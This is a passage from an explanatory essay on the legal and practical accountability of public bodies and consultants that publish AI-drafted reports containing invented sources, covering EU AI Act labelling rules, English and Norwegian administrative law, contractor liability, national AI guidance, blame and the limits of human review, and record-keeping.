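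The legal position is less clear if a dispatcher pastes calls into a general chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chatbot marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising implies they are allowed. If the provider excludes such uses, a control room that repurposes the chatbot to rank calls may take on the provider's duties. These include testing and documenting the model, which few control rooms could do for a model that another company built.

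The second document is a municipal plan drafted with the same chatbot. Annex III does not list drafting school, housing or flood plans, so Articles 14 and 26 would not normally apply. Read literally, the draft guidelines might make the chatbot high-risk even when an officer only uses it to shorten a paragraph, but they are not binding and do not cover this case.

A published plan may need a label if AI generated or altered its text. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label such text if it informs the public on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

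Under the European Commission's final guidelines (2026), the people doing this review must know the subject and examine the substance, and "fact-checking the accuracy of the content is a minimum requirement". Correcting the grammar, having a policy or giving cursory approval does not count as review. Substantive changes made with AI after the sign-off cancel the exemption. An EU municipality that published Tromsø's report today would need to label it, because nobody finished checking the sources.

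The municipality could also comply with Article 50 by adding the label and leaving every invented source in place, because the article does not require the text to be true. The label would show residents that AI was involved, and officials have a reason to check the text because checking removes the need for a label. Article 50 covers only published text, so a police report sent to a small safety group would fall outside it.

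An AI-written emergency warning may need a label if nobody has reviewed it properly. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI-written storm warning on a weather institute's social media account needs a label unless someone has reviewed it. A public safety warning approved by an official is exempt. Under the general test, however, an official who approved a flood alert in five seconds without checking the route would not have reviewed it.

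The third document is a consultant's report. Under the same guidelines, a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client about complying with regulations is not published text, so it needs no label while it stays with the client. Deloitte's clients in Australia and Canada, however, published its reports. If an EU government did the same, the text would reach the public. The labelling duty falls on the deployer, but the consultant would have used the AI and the government would have published the report. The European Commission treats an organisation as the deployer when contractors operate AI on its behalf and under its control. A consultancy using its own tools without telling the client does not fit that description well. The contract should therefore specify who checks the sources and who discloses the use of AI.

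### The older duty to find out

In Norway, section 13-1 of the Local Government Act of 2018 makes the municipal director responsible for ensuring that matters put to elected members are properly investigated and that the investigation gives them a factual and legal basis for their decision. Section 17 of the Public Administration Act of 1967 requires an authority to clarify a case as thoroughly as possible before deciding on the rights or duties of particular people. Both duties apply whether a person or a language model wrote the municipal report.

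English law has a similar but looser duty, which comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). In that case, the House of Lords ruled against a minister who had ordered a council to carry out a school reorganisation. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court stressed that the authority decides how much to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had enough information.

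A council could therefore lawfully rely on an officer's report without opening every source. It would be in a weaker position if nobody had followed up a colleague's doubts about the sources, as happened in Tromsø.

In *R (Mansell) v Tonbridge and Malling* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that an officer's report can make a planning permission unlawful if it seriously misleads councillors on a matter relevant to their decision and nobody corrects it before they vote. An invented flood study at the centre of a recommendation could meet this test. Judges are told to read such reports fairly and not to hunt for small faults, so a wrong publication year would not.

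False sources can also undermine a consultation. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), the Supreme Court found a council's consultation on council tax support unlawful because it gave residents a misleading picture of the alternatives. Residents who receive invented research have a comparable complaint, since false evidence prevents them from responding intelligently.

### When a false fact makes a decision unlawful

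In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the Court of Appeal set out four conditions for a mistake of fact. There must have been a mistake about an existing fact, including the availability of evidence. The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The person complaining, or their advisers, must not have caused the mistake. The mistake must have played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning.

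The false statements in the Birmingham case would probably not all meet these conditions. The claim that Maccabi Tel Aviv had played West Ham easily meets the first three, because anyone can look up the fixture list. It would probably fail the fourth, since nothing suggests that it persuaded anyone to exclude the supporters. The claim that Maccabi supporters threw people into the river was far more likely to be material. The legal test would be the same whether that claim came from Copilot or a misremembered meeting.

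A court may let an unlawful decision stand. Section 31(2A) of England's Senior Courts Act 1981 generally requires a judge to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. Norway's rule is more favourable to complainants. Under section 41 of the Public Administration Act, a decision remains valid despite a procedural error if there is reason to think the error did not determine its content. But in a 2009 case about zoning land for a new American embassy in Oslo (Rt. 2009 p. 661), the Supreme Court accepted that an error can invalidate a decision if the possibility that it influenced the decision is not entirely remote.

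If there were a one in ten chance that councillors would have voted differently without an invented study, a Norwegian court might well annul the decision, whereas an English court would probably find it highly likely that the result would have been the same. The figure is only illustrative, because judges do not calculate percentages. Both rules apply to decisions, so neither would have given parents in Tromsø much to challenge after the municipality withdrew its plan before a vote.

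### What a contractor owes

A consultancy cannot avoid liability by showing that software made the mistake. In England, section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 generally requires a business to provide services with reasonable care and skill. Citing a book that nobody has looked up is hard to reconcile with that standard. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot, rather than the airline, was responsible for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to a consultant's chatbot.

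Proving a breach is easier than recovering a large sum. Suppose a council pays £200,000 for a flood review, relies on an invented study in it and builds a £5 million wall it did not need. To recover the cost of the wall, the council would have to show that the study caused the decision and that the consultant's job included protecting it against that kind of loss, a question the Supreme Court considered in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021). If the council's own engineers had already recommended the wall, the council might recover only the cost of redoing the review. Many contracts also cap liability. These limits help explain why clients settle for partial refunds, as Australia's employment department did.

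Residents are in a weaker position because they have no contract with the consultant. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established that an adviser can owe a duty of care to someone with whom they have no contract, but *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) largely limited that duty to people the adviser knew would rely on the advice for a particular purpose. A consultant who writes for a health department does not normally owe that duty to every patient.

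The company that made the language model is even further removed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers injury and damage to private property. It does not cover a council's purely financial losses. It also does not treat information itself as a product, so it is uncertain whether the directive would help someone injured after following an AI-written evacuation route.

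### Rules for officials and suppliers

The main US federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It still counts as high-impact when a human oversees it, which avoids the problem with the European exemption for stationing firefighters. AI is presumed to be high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions in infrastructure, including the emergency services.

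Before using high-impact AI, agencies must test it and assess its likely effects. They must also monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using systems that fell short, although a senior official can waive a requirement in writing. A separate executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. A model that meets this requirement can still be wrong, and the order does not require anyone to check the model's sources.

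These rules bind federal agencies but not counties. FEMA would have to consider whether a planning tool like the one it piloted in 2024 was high-impact. A county emergency manager who drafts the same hazard mitigation plan in ChatGPT has no such duty unless state or local rules add one. The Missoula weather office is federal, but its AI drew only the background of a map, so the output was probably not the principal basis for any decision.

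Britain relies more on guidance. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. Central departments must also publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, which is why a record exists for Consult. An officer's one-off question to Copilot would not normally produce one. Procurement Policy Note 017 provides questions departments can ask bidders about whether they used AI to write a tender or will use it to deliver the service. These questions are optional, so a department that omits them may never find out.

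Under Australia's more direct guidance on advice, federal staff who use public AI tools should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of what they recommend. The Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model contract clauses that departments can use to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI and get approval for it. These clauses could have prevented the argument about what Deloitte had disclosed, but a supplier that fully discloses its AI use can still cite a book that does not exist.

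### The signature and the crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure. The person nearest the failure takes responsibility despite having had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close a valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. Many people blamed the operators, who had trusted the light.

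The opposing view is that whoever signs a document must answer for it. England's High Court came close to this view in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), after lawyers in two cases had cited invented authorities. It held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. It also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure they do.

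One good reason to insist on a responsible signatory is the evidence from Skitka and colleagues that accountability reduces errors. Residents also need to know whom to question, and being told that "the system made a mistake" does little to help them. An official who knows that a draft is unchecked can usually refuse to sign it, whereas a control-room operator may have to act on the instruments available.

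Elish's idea therefore fits a pilot or a reactor operator better than it fits the person who types a prompt. Someone who asks a chatbot for sources has chosen the tool and can look them up. The staff member under investigation for AI searches in Birmingham had more control over the false information than the officers who later repeated it. The police watchdog has yet to decide whether the staff member committed misconduct.

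The crumple zone better describes a reviewer who gets a long report on Friday, must sign it off by Tuesday and does not know that AI helped to write it. This reviewer has no real chance to check the report. Managers who set the deadline, refused extra staff or provided no training had more influence than the reviewer over whether the error got through.

Blame sometimes fell on senior staff. Tromsø's education director and Birmingham's chief constable both left their posts, but South Africa's communications department suspended two officials while its minister stayed in office. Rank shows only whether someone had the authority to delay publication, so a fair inquiry would also establish what each person knew and which sources they could open.

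The developers of the tools have faced much less scrutiny. PwC's evaluation of Tromsø and the inspection of the Birmingham evidence focused on how organisations used AI rather than why it produced confident falsehoods. That is understandable, since the organisations chose to rely on it. But developers also influence how often their models guess, and rules requiring officials to check AI outputs give developers no reason to reduce that guessing.

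### Whether review can work

Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty tools look acceptable. Green would instead require an agency to show that its oversight works before it adopts a tool, and to submit that evidence to public review.

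The criticism is persuasive for large amounts of text. Verifying a plan with 200 factual claims, at ten minutes per claim, would take over 33 hours. A reviewer given an afternoon will read for tone and obvious mistakes. Expertise does not solve this, because an experienced drainage engineer may notice that a flood level looks odd but still needs the gauge records to correct it.

More signatures add little if later reviewers rely on earlier ones. Suppose the first reviewer catches 80% of the false claims in a plan. A second reviewer who checks independently and equally well would catch 80% of the rest, so together they would find 96%. If the second assumes the first did the work and catches only 10% of the rest, together they would find 82%, two percentage points more than the first reviewer alone.

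Review can work when the task is small enough and the evidence is at hand, for example when checking a single evacuation route or the few claims a recommendation depends on.

An office could also test how well its reviewers catch errors, as Green's proposal implies. A manager could plant ten false statements in a copy of an old plan, mix it in with other drafts and see how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only three, having a human check every document is a poor safeguard. Someone would need to keep a list of the planted errors and destroy the copy afterwards.

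### Records that show who relied on what

The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated, because an organisational chart does not prove oversight. These records show who should have acted. An investigator also needs to know what the reviewer saw, what they checked and whether the check changed their mind.

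| Record | What it helps to establish | Case it could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and full answer, with the date and tool | Whether the false statement came from AI | Police claims about Amsterdam |
| Dated drafts | Whether a source came before or after the conclusion | South Africa's immigration paper |
| The officer's view before seeing the AI's answer | Whether the answer changed it | Tromsø's choice of eight schools |
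| The claims checked, by whom and against what | Whether anyone verified the text | Deloitte's corrected reports |

Offices are least likely to record what the officer thought before opening the draft, but that record may be the most useful. Without such a record, Mastrianni and colleagues might have blamed the AI for wrong answers that clinicians had already chosen. The officer could write one line beforehand, such as "I expect to recommend closing the bridge".

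Even a complete log cannot prove that an officer relied on the model's answer. The officer may not have believed it, or may have reached the same view from a phone call. If the file includes the officer's initial view, the model's answer and the final recommendation, an investigator can at least see whether the recommendation is closer to the answer than the initial view was.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose. Newfoundland and Labrador published Deloitte's plan six months before a reporter found the false citations, so the logs from its drafting could already have been deleted. In Birmingham, the police watchdog announced its misconduct notices nearly a year after the Copilot search. A client in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. Six months is only a minimum, and it does not apply to ordinary drafting, so an office should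 keep these records for as long as it keeps the decision file.

Keeping chat logs longer has drawbacks. Prompts may contain residents' personal details, which data protection law does not allow an office to keep without good reason. Staff may also move to private accounts if they know that anyone can request their logs, as Norway's ruling on the Tromsø logs allows. An approved tool that saves each conversation to the case file would make that less likely, provided it is at least as convenient as the chatbot on an officer's phone.
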